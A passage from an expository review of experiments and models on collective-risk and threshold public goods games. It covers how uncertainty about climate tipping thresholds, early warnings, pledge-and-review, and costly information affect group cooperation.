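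Players who did not know the threshold pledged more and broke most of their pledges. They proposed an average of about 166 chips, well below the 200 that would have been best for the group, and only about a third proposed 200. Many said afterwards that they had wanted to name a realistic figure or one that would encourage others to give. Pledges added up to slightly less than the proposals, and players gave about half of what they pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent of players gave less than they had pledged, compared with 75 percent when both were uncertain.

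The players' explanations fit the incentives. About 70 percent of those who knew the threshold said they had made their pledge to signal what they would really do or to build trust. Most of those who did not know it said they had wanted to stimulate contributions by others. Around half of the players who knew the threshold trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges, compared with a tenth of those who did not. Players in all four treatments reported similar levels of trust in people generally, so the difference seems to come from the game rather than from who happened to be in each group. However, players answered these questions after seeing how the game had turned out, which may have influenced their answers.

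The questionnaire also helps to exclude two other explanations, biased guesses about the threshold and attitudes to risk. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked players to guess the threshold before the wheel stopped, the average guess was 151 in one treatment and 153 in the other, close to the true average of 150. In earlier studies of shared resources, by contrast, people overestimated the size of an uncertain resource and so took too much. The roughly 60 percent of players who preferred a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing gave no more and no less than the others.

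Only 10 percent of players facing an uncertain threshold said they were very satisfied with the outcome, against 63 percent of those who knew both the threshold and the loss. Yet about half of the players in each of these treatments did not wish at all that they had given a different amount. This makes sense for the players facing an uncertain threshold, because they were in a prisoners' dilemma. Given what the others had done, a player who gave more would have lost money and almost certainly still suffered the catastrophe.

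### The dividing line

A range of 100 chips is very wide, and a narrower one should do less damage. The payoffs allow an exact prediction of how narrow it must be. Let *w* be the width of the range of possible thresholds. Inside the range, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*, so it saves its giver an average of €15/*w* and also returns €0.05. A player will give a costly chip, at a price of €1, if

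15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1

which is the same as

*w* ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8

In general, this critical width equals the loss divided by the difference between the price of a costly chip and the private return on it. If the range is narrower, it is an equilibrium for everyone to give enough to remove all risk, and also for everyone to give nothing. If the range is wider, the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing.

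The formula also gives the smallest loss that would lead self-interested players to contribute their costly chips. For a range from 100 to 200, that loss is €95 per player, about three times what each player has at the start. Yet the group as a whole is better off removing the risk whenever the loss exceeds €5. For any loss between €5 and €95, all ten players would like to avert the catastrophe, but none has a selfish reason to pay for it. When the threshold is known to be 150, this conflict arises only for losses between €2.50 and €5.25.

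The derivation assumes that every threshold in the range is equally likely, which Barrett points out is a favourable case for cooperation. The range has a maximum, so a group that gives 200 chips is completely safe, and the risk rises as soon as anyone gives less. Under a bell-shaped distribution, very high thresholds are possible but unlikely, so the last few units of effort add almost no safety and nobody has much reason to supply them. In Barrett's model, players facing such a distribution can still coordinate on reducing the risk if the range is very narrow, the loss is large and there are few players, but they contribute less than the total that would be best for them all.

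### Testing the line with five ranges

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with the same game and five threshold ranges, all centred on 150. Of the 500 students in the results, 300 were new. The other 200, who were in the groups with a known threshold or the widest range, came from the 2012 experiment.

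| Possible thresholds | Value of one more costly chip to its giver | Mean total pledged | Mean total given | Lowest and highest total | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the 150th chip | 147 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 151 | 153.5 | 148 and 160 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 151 | 117.4 | 80 and 139 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 154 | 112.9 | 68 and 130 | 46% |
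| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 158 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 18% |

Cooperation breaks down between the second and third rows of the table. Suppose the group would give just enough to be safe, but a player who is due to give 16 chips keeps the six costly ones. This saves the player €6 and forgoes €0.30 in returns. If the threshold is somewhere between 145 and 155, it also creates a 60 percent chance of losing €15, leaving the player €3.30 worse off on average. If the threshold is somewhere between 140 and 160, the chance is only 30 percent, and the player gains €1.20 on average. The safe total is nearly the same in both games (155 and 160 chips), so the burden on each player can hardly explain the difference in behaviour.

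Every group with the narrower range gave at least 148 chips, while no group with the wider range gave more than 139, one chip short of the point at which the risk would have begun to fall. Players with the wider range mostly agreed on the goal. Sixty-nine percent proposed a total of 160 and 64 percent pledged 16 chips, but only a third gave that many. These players were also the most likely to feel betrayed. Thirty percent felt strongly that others had betrayed their trust, compared with 10 percent when the threshold was known and 16 percent when it was between 100 and 200, where few had expected much.

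Cooperation within the narrow range of 145 to 155 chips was good but imperfect. Four of the ten groups gave at least 155 chips and were completely safe. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe this as 40 percent of groups avoiding catastrophe. That is a strict way of counting, because the other six groups had a 30 to 80 percent chance of escaping. The shortfalls may have arisen partly because ten players cannot split 155 chips equally. Five had to give 16 and five 15, with no obvious way of deciding who. Low pledges were also more damaging than with a known threshold, where players made up the difference. In the 145 to 155 game, some players gave more than they had pledged, but others gave less.

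The formula predicts that cooperation breaks down at a width of 15.8. The results show a break somewhere between 10 and 20, which fits the prediction, but they cannot distinguish 15.8 from 12 or 18. The experiments also varied only the width. According to the formula, a loss of €30 would raise the critical width to 31.6 and make cooperation possible in the 140 to 160 and 135 to 165 games. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, and doing so would be a more demanding check on the theory than trying another range of thresholds.

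Theory predicts that self-interested players beyond the line will give nothing in any of the last three games, yet groups gave significantly less with the widest range than with the two intermediate ones. Trust and honest pledging also declined steadily as the range widened. Players seem to respond to the amount of uncertainty as well as to the change in the type of game. Negotiators might therefore gain something by reducing uncertainty even without crossing the line, though the additional chips in this experiment were too few to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

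The players also had only one chance to decide. As Hurlstone and colleagues note, players could judge one another only by their pledges, while countries can see over many years what others have done. The uncertainty also stayed the same throughout the game, with no warning to narrow it.

### An uncertain threshold compared with none

Players facing an uncertain threshold gave far more than the predicted zero, as people usually do in a prisoners' dilemma. Part of the reason is that giving all ten cheap chips cost a player only €0.50 net and earned the other nine players €0.50 each. When the threshold was between 100 and 200, 36 percent of players gave exactly ten chips, and only a quarter gave any costly ones.

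The prospect of catastrophe may have encouraged some of this generosity. To test this, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, had 100 more students play the same game without a threshold or the €15 loss. They compared these ten groups with the 2012 groups that had a threshold of 150 or one between 100 and 200.

| Game | Payoff if all do what is best for the group | Payoff if all follow self-interest | Mean total given |
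|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | €35 | €31 | 49 |
| Threshold of 150 | €32.50 | €32.50, if players coordinate | 151 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 | €30 | €16 | 77 |

Self-interested players would give nothing in either the first or the third game. The real players gave over 50% more with an uncertain threshold than with none, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that players gave more because more was at stake, as happens in public goods games with a higher return. Failing to cooperate costs each player €4 without a threshold and €14 with an uncertain one. Struwe and her colleagues found no such response in one-off decisions, but Barrett and Dannenberg's students had practised five times, which may explain the difference.

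The extra giving did little for the players. Nine of the ten groups with an uncertain threshold still gave too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. The additional 28 chips earned each player €1.40 in ordinary returns and prevented almost none of the €15 loss. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that by speaking of "dangerous" climate change, negotiators have probably brought about somewhat larger emission cuts, though not enough to avert a catastrophe. The experiment is modest evidence for a claim about governments, but it does show that people who take a danger seriously can do more because of it and still do far too little to protect themselves.

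All three papers use the same 20 groups for the known threshold and the widest range, and the 800 students tested across them were all at one German university. The papers should therefore count as one experiment, extended over time, rather than three separate confirmations.

### When uncertainty increases contributions

Earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds usually had five players who could not communicate. Barrett and Dannenberg list twelve such experiments, four of which gave participants false information about the game or their payoffs. Most found that uncertainty reduced contributions or led people to take more from a shared resource, though in several the effect appeared only when the range was very wide. But a 2001 experiment by Suleiman and colleagues found the opposite when the average threshold was low.

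There is a theoretical reason to expect such exceptions. In *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, McBride (2004) proved that for a large class of distributions, greater uncertainty raises equilibrium contributions when the public good is valuable enough and lowers them when it is not. Barrett and Dannenberg's result is consistent with this, because uncertainty can have either effect in their game, depending on the size of the loss. Uncertainty makes the 150th chip less likely to be the one that prevents the loss, but gives every chip from the 101st to the 200th a small chance of being that chip. When the loss is €15, that chance is too small to justify the price of a costly chip. If the loss were €100, it would be large enough. Players would then have an equilibrium in which they gave all 200 chips, whereas with a known threshold they would stop at 150.

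So uncertainty destroys cooperation only when losses are small relative to the range and the cost of acting. But the evidence for the other half of McBride's prediction is weak. His own experiment supported the predictions only moderately, and players' choices were not consistent with maximising their expected earnings. In Barrett and Dannenberg's data, groups gave slightly more with a threshold of 145 to 155 than with one of exactly 150, as the theory implies, but the difference was under three chips and could easily be due to chance.

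If not knowing the threshold prevents cooperation, players might pay to learn it. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, studied this possibility in a mathematical model with no human participants. Each group member decides whether to contribute, and the group avoids a likely loss if enough of them do. Nobody knows how many are enough, but anyone can pay a fee to find out. Over time, players tend to copy strategies that earn more.

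In the model, cheap information about the threshold made groups more successful, but expensive information made them less successful. A selfish player who knows the threshold can contribute when that will be decisive and save the cost when it will not. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that this knowledge is never worth more to the player than the cost of contributing, however large the loss the group faces, so the fee has to be low. Because selfish players ignore the other members' losses, they can buy too little information, just as they contribute too little. When buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk.

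## Unknown odds, repeated rounds and reviewed pledges

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when the threshold was unknown, but players decided only once and knew the exact odds of every possible threshold. Governments act repeatedly, can watch what others do, and rarely know the odds. In most experiments that add these features, the effect is milder. An unknown threshold still lowers contributions, but groups that play several rounds give far more than self-interested players would be expected to give.

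### When even the odds are unknown

In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) reused the ten-round game that Milinski and his colleagues designed, in which six players start with €40 each. Any group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money. The 180 students, again in Magdeburg, formed ten groups in each of three treatments. In the first, the threshold was €120. In the second, it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240.

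The third treatment introduced ambiguity, meaning players did not even know the odds. Before the game, one student went to another room and distributed 52 balls among the 13 values however they liked, without knowing why. At the end, a volunteer drew one of the balls to set the threshold. The players knew about this procedure, but neither they nor the experimenters knew how the student had distributed the balls.

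When all 13 values are equally likely, a group does best by giving €100, which leaves each player with an expected €12. Giving more is not worthwhile because it leaves players with too little money to protect. Self-interested players would together give €40 or less. If all six plan to give €20 but one gives nothing, the total falls from €120 to €100, and the chance of reaching the threshold drops only from 7 in 13 to 6 in 13. The player who gave nothing keeps twice as much money, so that player's expected payoff rises from €11.70 to €20.60.

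Groups gave an average of €121 when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds, and €83 when they knew neither. The table shows how many groups out of ten gave enough to meet various possible thresholds.

| Possible threshold | Threshold known to be €120 | Odds known | Odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| €60 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| €80 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| €100 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
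| €120 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The groups that knew only the odds averaged almost exactly the €100 that was best for them, so they hardly collapsed. Not knowing the odds made totals more erratic, ranging from €26 to €118. If all 13 thresholds had been equally likely in both treatments, the average group would have had a 43 percent chance of success with known odds and 36 percent with unknown odds.

The gap between €101 and €83 could be due to chance (p = 0.19), although Dannenberg and colleagues describe the effect of ambiguity as particularly severe. An earlier version of the study, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011), includes two more treatments, in which thresholds near €120 were the most likely. In one of them, 12 participants each added a ball of their choice to the bag, which made the odds slightly ambiguous. Groups gave €99 without the extra balls and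 €84 with them. In a rough test that combines both pairs of treatments, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is about 3 percent. Ambiguity probably does some harm beyond that of an unknown threshold, but how much is uncertain.

### Early and equal contributions

Players proposed a total for their group before the first and sixth rounds. The average first proposal was between €122 and €124 in all three main treatments, so players facing ambiguity started with about the same ambitions as the others. In their groups, the total contributed was only weakly correlated with proposals (0.24) but strongly correlated with first-round contributions (0.78). The group that finished with €26 had given €6 in the first round, and the group that finished with €118 had given €14. When the threshold was known, the correlation between first-round contributions and the final total was strongly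 negative, because groups that started slowly caught up.

Dannenberg and colleagues attribute this to conditional cooperation, the willingness to give if enough others do. A proposal costs nothing, so other players learn little from it about the proposer's intentions, whereas giving even €2 is a small sacrifice. If all six players give €2 in the first round, nobody has been exploited and everyone has a reason to continue. If two give nothing, the others may cut back. They also have a selfish reason to make up the shortfall when the threshold is known, but that reason largely disappears when it is unknown. Forty percent of the players facing ambiguity said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25 percent of those who knew the odds and 3 percent of those who knew the threshold.

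The explanation is plausible, but nobody assigned groups at random to a good or bad start, and six generous people would give a lot at the start and at the end even if they ignored one another. Under ambiguity, groups that shared the burden unequally also gave much less in total (correlation −0.87), but unequal sharing may be a result of failure as well as a cause, since some players stop giving before others when cooperation breaks down.

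### A number to aim at

Brown and Kroll (2017), in *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe*, tested 378 students at Colorado State University in a similar game without communication. Each group of six played three ten-round games, one of which counted for payment. In half the treatments everyone started with $40, and in the other half three players started with $50 and three with $30.

Each group faced one of three threats. Some had a known threshold of $120 and a 50 percent chance of losing everything if they missed it. For others, the risk of losing everything fell steadily from 100 percent if they gave nothing to zero if they gave $120. The rest faced an unknown threshold, equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $120, and were certain to lose everything if they missed it.

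| Threat | Average total, equal wealth | Games reaching $120 | Average total, unequal wealth | Games reaching $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | $113 | 18 of 30 | $116 | 21 of 30 |
| Steadily falling risk | $110 | 9 of 36 | $116 | 18 of 33 |
| Unknown threshold | $94 | 0 of 30 | $97 | 0 of 30 |

No group with an unknown threshold gave the $120 that would have made it safe, but a group that gave $94 had a 78 percent chance of avoiding the loss. If its members contributed equally, each could expect about $19, nearly as much as the $20 each would get from full cooperation. Self-interested players would have given about $36 in total and expected $10.20 each. Players had a strong incentive to free ride, since one who gave nothing while the other five gave $20 each could expect $33.

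This result is much better than the one in the one-shot game with thresholds from 100 to 200 chips, but the test was also easier. The unknown threshold was never higher than the known one and was only half as high on average. Every dollar reduced the risk, whereas in the one-shot game the first 100 chips did not reduce it. These differences may explain the better result as much as the repeated rounds do.

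The second and third threats describe identical incentives differently. A group that gives $60, for example, has a 50 percent chance of losing everything under either description. Yet groups gave significantly more when told that the threshold was $120 and that the risk fell as they approached it. Part of the harm from an unknown threshold therefore seems to come from having no obvious number to aim at. Brown and Kroll conclude that climate negotiators have been wise to emphasise a threshold. Their result supports naming a safe level, although groups reached $120 less often when the risk fell gradually than when missing the threshold caused a sudden jump in risk.

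Unequal wealth did no visible harm under any of the three threats. It even raised contributions under the falling risk, which Brown and Kroll cannot explain and suspect is an anomaly. The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of games, because the same ten to twelve groups played all the games in each treatment.

### Grading one another's pledges

The 2015 Paris Agreement relies on countries setting their own targets and reviewing one another's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether this review makes people give more. They put 195 students into groups of five and gave each player five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1. The group's threshold lay between 50 and 100 chips, and every player lost €20 if the group missed it.

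Within that range, each chip lowered the chance of the loss by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to every player, and also returned €0.05 to each. A chip that cost €1 therefore brought its giver €0.45 and the group as a whole €2.25. Self-interested players would contribute only if the range were narrower than about 21 chips, according to the formula for the dividing line, but here it was 50 chips wide.

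Players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal was adopted. They then pledged individual amounts and gave their chips in two stages. In three of the four treatments they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. Everyone saw the average grades, which had no effect on payoffs.

Without a review, players proposed about 79 chips on average. Reviews after the pledges or at the end raised proposals by about 13 chips. Pledges rose too, mainly because players pledged more when the target was higher. A review after the pledges or between the stages made no detectable difference to contributions. Contributions were 19 percent higher with a review at the end, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

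Barrett and Dannenberg call the effect on contributions relatively small. But the review at the end was associated with a fall in the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent, which would be a very useful reduction if it were real. With about ten groups per treatment, the experiment is too small to rule out either a useful effect or no effect. The evidence that reviews raise targets is stronger, so a more ambitious target after a review is a poor guide to how much the group will contribute.

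The grades were sensible. In the review between stages, they depended on what players had given and hardly at all on what they had pledged. At the end, players who had pledged more received worse grades than others who gave the same amount, presumably for breaking their promises. But a bad grade carried no penalty, and by then it was too late to give more.

Early contributions were again higher in the more generous groups. In the 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips, players gave an average of 12.6 chips in the first stage, compared with 5.8 in the six groups that gave 50 or fewer. The more generous groups had almost no members who gave five chips or fewer in that stage, while the least generous groups had between one and two on average.

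### Not knowing when the game ends

Players may know how much they need to give but not how long they have to give it. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*. Students in Brussels played the same six-player game, with its original target of 120 units and a 90 percent risk of loss. Twelve groups knew they had ten rounds. For 14 groups, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round. For another 15 groups, the chance was one in five, starting after round 6. The average length was ten rounds in every treatment.

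Timing uncertainty does not reduce the reward for reaching the target. Each player could give up to 4 units per round, so a group could raise all 120 units in five rounds, before the game could end, and pay no more than a group that waited. When the threshold is unknown, however, a group must always pay more to be safer, and each player would rather someone else paid the extra.

Uncertainty about the deadline led people to give earlier, which is useful because a known deadline encourages delay. In the simulations in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012), a common strategy was to give a fair share as late as possible. But the Brussels groups did not succeed more often under uncertainty. About two-thirds reached the target when they knew the deadline, about as many did with moderate uncertainty, and fewer did when the game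 could end after round 6. Some members were apparently reluctant to pay so much so soon without knowing whether the others would follow.

Contributions in successful groups also became less equal as the uncertainty grew, with fewer players giving exactly their fair share of 20 units. Members of these groups tended to match what the others had given in the previous round when the deadline was uncertain, whereas those with a known deadline were slightly more likely to make up for low contributions.

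### When wider uncertainty raises contributions

The strongest challenge to the idea that an unknown threshold harms cooperation comes from McBride's theory, which he published in 2006. In his model, each player either gives a fixed amount or gives nothing, and everyone receives a benefit if enough players give. A gift is decisive if the group reaches the threshold with it and would miss it without it. A self-interested player should give if

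chance of being decisive × value of the benefit ≥ cost of giving

Suppose there are five players and giving costs €3. The table shows how many will give in the equilibrium with the most givers.

| Value of the benefit to each player | Threshold is 3 | Threshold is 2, 3 or 4 | Threshold is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6 | 3 givers | 0 | 0 |
| €10 | 3 givers | 4 givers | 0 |
| €20 | 3 givers | 4 givers | 5 givers |

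In the middle column, a player who expects three others to give has a one-in-three chance of being decisive, which happens if the threshold is 4. If the benefit is €10, that chance is worth €3.33, just enough to justify paying €3. In the last column, the chance is only one in five. It is worth €2 if the benefit is €10, so nobody gives, but €4 if the benefit is €20, so everyone gives.

Players can give more without being better off. When the benefit is €20, the group is certain to obtain it in all three columns, but it pays €9 when the threshold is known and €15 when the threshold could be anything from 1 to 5. Even in the most favourable case, uncertainty makes the group pay for gifts that will probably be unnecessary.

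*Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) tested the theory with students in Los Angeles. They played up to 30 rounds in groups of five, which the computer reshuffled each round. Giving cost one token, and the benefit was worth three tokens in one session and six in the other thirteen. With the smaller benefit, the theory predicted three givers when the threshold was known to be 3 and none when it could be anything from 1 to 5. From the eighth round on, the averages were 2.67 and 2.30. With the larger benefit, the number of givers was predicted to rise from three to five under the wider range, but the average rose only from 3.43 to 3.56.

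The small rise is weak evidence that uncertainty helps. The range of thresholds changed halfway through six of the sessions with the larger benefit, and players gave more under the wider range in three of them and less in the other three. A safer reading is that uncertainty did little harm when the benefit was large compared with the cost. That is still very different from the collapse in the one-shot chip game.

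The dividing line explains this difference. McBride's sessions with the larger benefit had at most five possible thresholds, and the benefit was six times the cost. In the chip game with a range of 100, the loss was only about 16 times the net cost of a costly chip. Even a very valuable benefit therefore cannot sustain cooperation if the range keeps widening. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (Nitzan and Romano, 1990) had already shown that enough uncertainty always leads self-interested players to provide too little.

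Real players follow the rule only loosely. McBride asked players how many others they expected to give, and used the answers to estimate how likely each player thought their own gift was to be decisive. Only 65 percent of decisions matched the rule. The probability of giving rose gradually with the perceived chance of being decisive, from just under half when that chance was far too low to justify the cost to about three-quarters when it was far more than enough. This gradual response would explain why many people keep giving when theory predicts that no one will, and why they give only slightly more when it predicts that everyone will.

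## Warnings that narrow the uncertainty

Cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game recovered once the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Scientists may be able to narrow such a range in practice, because some systems change in measurable ways as they approach a threshold. For example, climate feedbacks may strengthen, or data may show that the system is losing its ability to recover from disturbances. If scientists could use such signs to locate the threshold precisely enough, cooperation might recover in time to keep the system from crossing it.

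Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew the narrow range from the start, but a real warning would reach people who had already faced a wide range for years. By then they might have stopped cooperating and have too little time left to recover.

### A warning halfway through the game

Hurlstone and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment with 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia. They used the rules of Dannenberg and colleagues' ten-round game, with six players per group and $40 for each player. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Before rounds 1 and 6, players proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution.

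Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 started with a threshold that was equally likely to be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $240. Before round 6, ten of these 30 groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132.

| What players knew | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
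|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| Wide warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| Narrow warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

Groups that received the wide warning gave slightly more, but the warning did not improve their chances of success. Both warnings ruled out the low thresholds that a group might have met by luck, so groups had to give more after a warning to keep the same odds. For example, a total of $101 has a 42 percent chance of success if the threshold lies between $0 and $240, a 24 percent chance if it lies between $84 and $156, and no chance if it lies between $108 and $132.

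The incentives help explain why only the narrow warning had a clear effect. Suppose a group is on track to give $120 in equal shares, leaving each player $20, and one player considers giving another $1. If the range is *w* dollars wide, the extra dollar raises the chance of success by 1/*w*. Success saves 90 percent of the player's $20, so the extra dollar brings the player an average benefit of $18/*w*. Giving it up costs the player less than $1, because most of it would be lost anyway if the group failed. With an even chance of success, a dollar kept is worth 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $0.55.

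| Range of possible thresholds | Benefit to a player of giving $1 more | Total from self-interested players | Best total for the group | Average total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $240 | $0.08 | $11 | $107 | $101 |
| $84 to $156 | $0.25 | $99 | $156 | $109 |
| $108 to $132 | $0.75 | $125 | $132 | $124 |

The benefit exceeds $0.55 only in the narrow range. As a group's chance of success rises, each dollar a player keeps becomes more valuable, and self-interested players stop giving when the benefit equals the cost. With either warning, they might also give nothing, since no player can reach the range alone.

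In theory, the wide warning should have raised the total contributed by purely selfish players from $11 to $99. But real groups contributed about $100 even without a warning, so the wide warning gave them no selfish reason to contribute more. The narrow warning gave them a selfish reason to contribute as much as $125, and they contributed almost exactly that. The match may be partly luck, because groups proposed totals close to $120, the middle of the range.

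The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the last five rounds (p = 0.002), though they peaked in round 6, immediately after the warning, and then declined. Its effect on success is less certain, because the difference between 7 successes in 10 and 3 in 10 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), as could the difference between a 61 and a 42 percent chance of avoiding the loss (p = 0.16).

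Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning contributed the $132 that guaranteed success. Falling short was an expensive mistake. If each player gives $20, the group has an even chance of success and each player can expect to finish with $11, whereas if each gives $22, everyone keeps $18 for certain. However, a player who gives $20 while the others give $22 can expect $18.50, so each player still has a small incentive to withhold the last $2.

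### A warning that the threshold is nearer

The 2025 warnings narrowed the range but left its midpoint at $120. Scientists might instead discover that the danger is closer than they had thought and takes more effort to avoid. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested such a warning with 750 people recruited online. The rules were much the same, but groups had five members, each with 40 tokens worth £0.50 apiece. Each of the six treatments had 25 groups.

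| Threshold at the start | Threshold after the warning | Groups that gave at least 100 tokens | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No warning | 100% | Not needed |
| 50 to 150 | No warning | 80% | Not compared |
| 150 | No warning | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | No warning | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150 | 135 to 165 | 96% | 28% |
| 50 to 150 | 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

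The paper gives a success rate of 90 percent instead of 96 for the groups with the less precise warning, but 90 percent of 25 groups would be 22.5 groups. The paper's p-value of 0.19 for the comparison with unwarned groups fits 24 successes in 25.

Even when players knew the threshold was 150, more than a third of groups missed it. Giving a fair share of 30 tokens left each player with 10, compared with 4 if nobody gave anything. With a threshold of 100, a fair share left them with 20. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that knowing a threshold may not be enough when reaching it is costly. But Milinski and his colleagues had already found something similar in 2011, when none of their all-poor groups reached a known target that required everything they had.

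Both warnings raised contributions sharply. In the last five rounds, warned groups gave significantly more than unwarned groups with either uncertain range. But the warned groups reached 150 tokens only about as often as groups that had faced a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning may help people avoid the threshold they originally expected but not be enough to help them avoid the nearer one, and that rewards, punishment or reputation will also be needed.

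That may be right, but the groups also had very little time. Five players giving the maximum of 4 tokens for five rounds can add only 100 tokens. Before the warning, groups gave roughly what was best for them under the original range, or about 60 tokens by the halfway point. To reach 150, they then needed 90 of the 100 tokens they could still give, so they would fall short if players gave 2 tokens instead of 4 more than five times. A group with fewer than 50 tokens at halftime could not reach 150. The experiment therefore cannot show whether players were unwilling to give enough or were warned too late. Time was less of a problem in the 2025 game, where six players could still add $120 after the warning.

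In practice, more precise warnings are likely to come later, because the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it. Neither experiment tested this trade-off, since every warning arrived before round 6. An early but vague warning might do more good than a precise one near the end, or people might ignore it as they did the wide warning in the 2025 experiment.

### How precise a warning must be

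Hurlstone and colleagues conclude from both experiments that a warning must place the threshold within about 10 percent to change behaviour much, but a range of that width has not had the same effect in every experiment. The successful range of $108 to $132 extends 10 percent either side of its middle, while 145 to 155 extends only about 3 percent. A range of 135 to 165 also extends 10 percent either side. Cooperation failed with that range in Barrett and Dannenberg's one-shot game, but a warning with the same range raised contributions significantly in the experiment with 750 people. The precision needed seems to depend on the size of the loss and the cost of avoiding it, as the formula for the dividing line implies, so no single percentage is likely to apply to the climate or other problems.

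Uncertainty is not always harmful. Groups facing a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens gave about as much as groups that knew it was 100, though somewhat fewer reached 100 (p = 0.05). Hurlstone and colleagues attribute this to the range, which was narrower than in earlier repeated games. When the threshold is uncertain, groups in their experiments tend to give about the total that is best for the group. In the 2025 game, uncertainty lowered this best total from $120 to $107. With the narrower range and a low threshold, it raised the best total from 100 to 119 tokens, so there was no reason to expect contributions to fall. With a high threshold, it lowered the best total from 150 to 144, just short of the success mark. The explanation fits the results fairly well, although the predicted increase of 19 tokens at the low threshold did not clearly appear.

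Players' second proposals and pledges, made before round 6, predicted their group's final total much better than those made at the start. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore suggest that countries submit new pledges after a warning. This is sensible, but the second pledges had an obvious advantage as predictors because players had already seen half the game.

All these warnings came as a surprise. People who expect one might behave differently, perhaps by holding back until it arrives.

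### Private knowledge and visible research

The warnings in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiments were also free, and everyone in the group saw the same one. Countries often have different information, and an older experiment suggests that this makes cooperation harder. In *Crossing the Point of No Return*, Fischbacher, Güth and Levati (2011) gave each member of a four-person group a number from 3 to 8. If the group contributed less than the sum of the four numbers, everyone's earnings fell by half in one version and by 9 percent in another. In some groups, all four members received the same number and knew it, while in others each player knew only their own.

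In both cases, the group would reach the threshold exactly if everyone gave their own number. When the penalty was half of earnings, self-interested players had reason to give that amount if they expected the others to do the same. Yet many players were unwilling to give enough, particularly when the numbers were private. A player with an 8 may suspect that the others have lower numbers and think it unfair to give more than they do.

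Players can also benefit from seeing that others have looked for information, even without learning what they found. In *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), each player in a pair had 10 units and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20, and reaching it earned the pair a bonus of 30. In two of the three treatments, players could buy a signal about the threshold that was right 90 percent of the time.

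Pairs reached the threshold 27 percent of the time when no signal was available, 39 percent when players could buy one privately, and 50 percent when each could see whether the other had bought one. When both bought the signal, they succeeded 54 percent of the time if the purchases were private and 69 percent if they were visible. Players gave more when they saw that their partner had also bought a signal, and less when the partner had not. Buying a signal apparently showed that a player was serious about reaching the threshold.

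Two players pursuing a bonus have a much easier task than a group trying to avoid a loss. Stangenberg and Xu mention a 2024 experiment by Deb and colleagues in which groups of four faced a possible catastrophe, and being able to buy information made them less successful. The players faced different risks and did not adjust their beliefs enough to what they learned.

### Models of costly information

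The remaining evidence comes from mathematical models without human players. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that information about the threshold helps groups when it is cheap but harms them when it is expensive. In their model, random groups of eight from a population of 100 face a possible loss. Contributing costs a tenth of what a player has, and the threshold, which is the number of contributors needed, can be anything from zero to eight. Players either always contribute, never contribute, or pay to learn the threshold and then follow a fixed rule, such as contributing only if the group needs at least four contributors.

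As in McBride's model, a self-interested player contributes only if the chance of being decisive is large enough to justify the cost. If all nine thresholds are equally likely, that chance is one in nine, so giving up a tenth of the endowment is worthwhile only if the risk of loss exceeds 90 percent.

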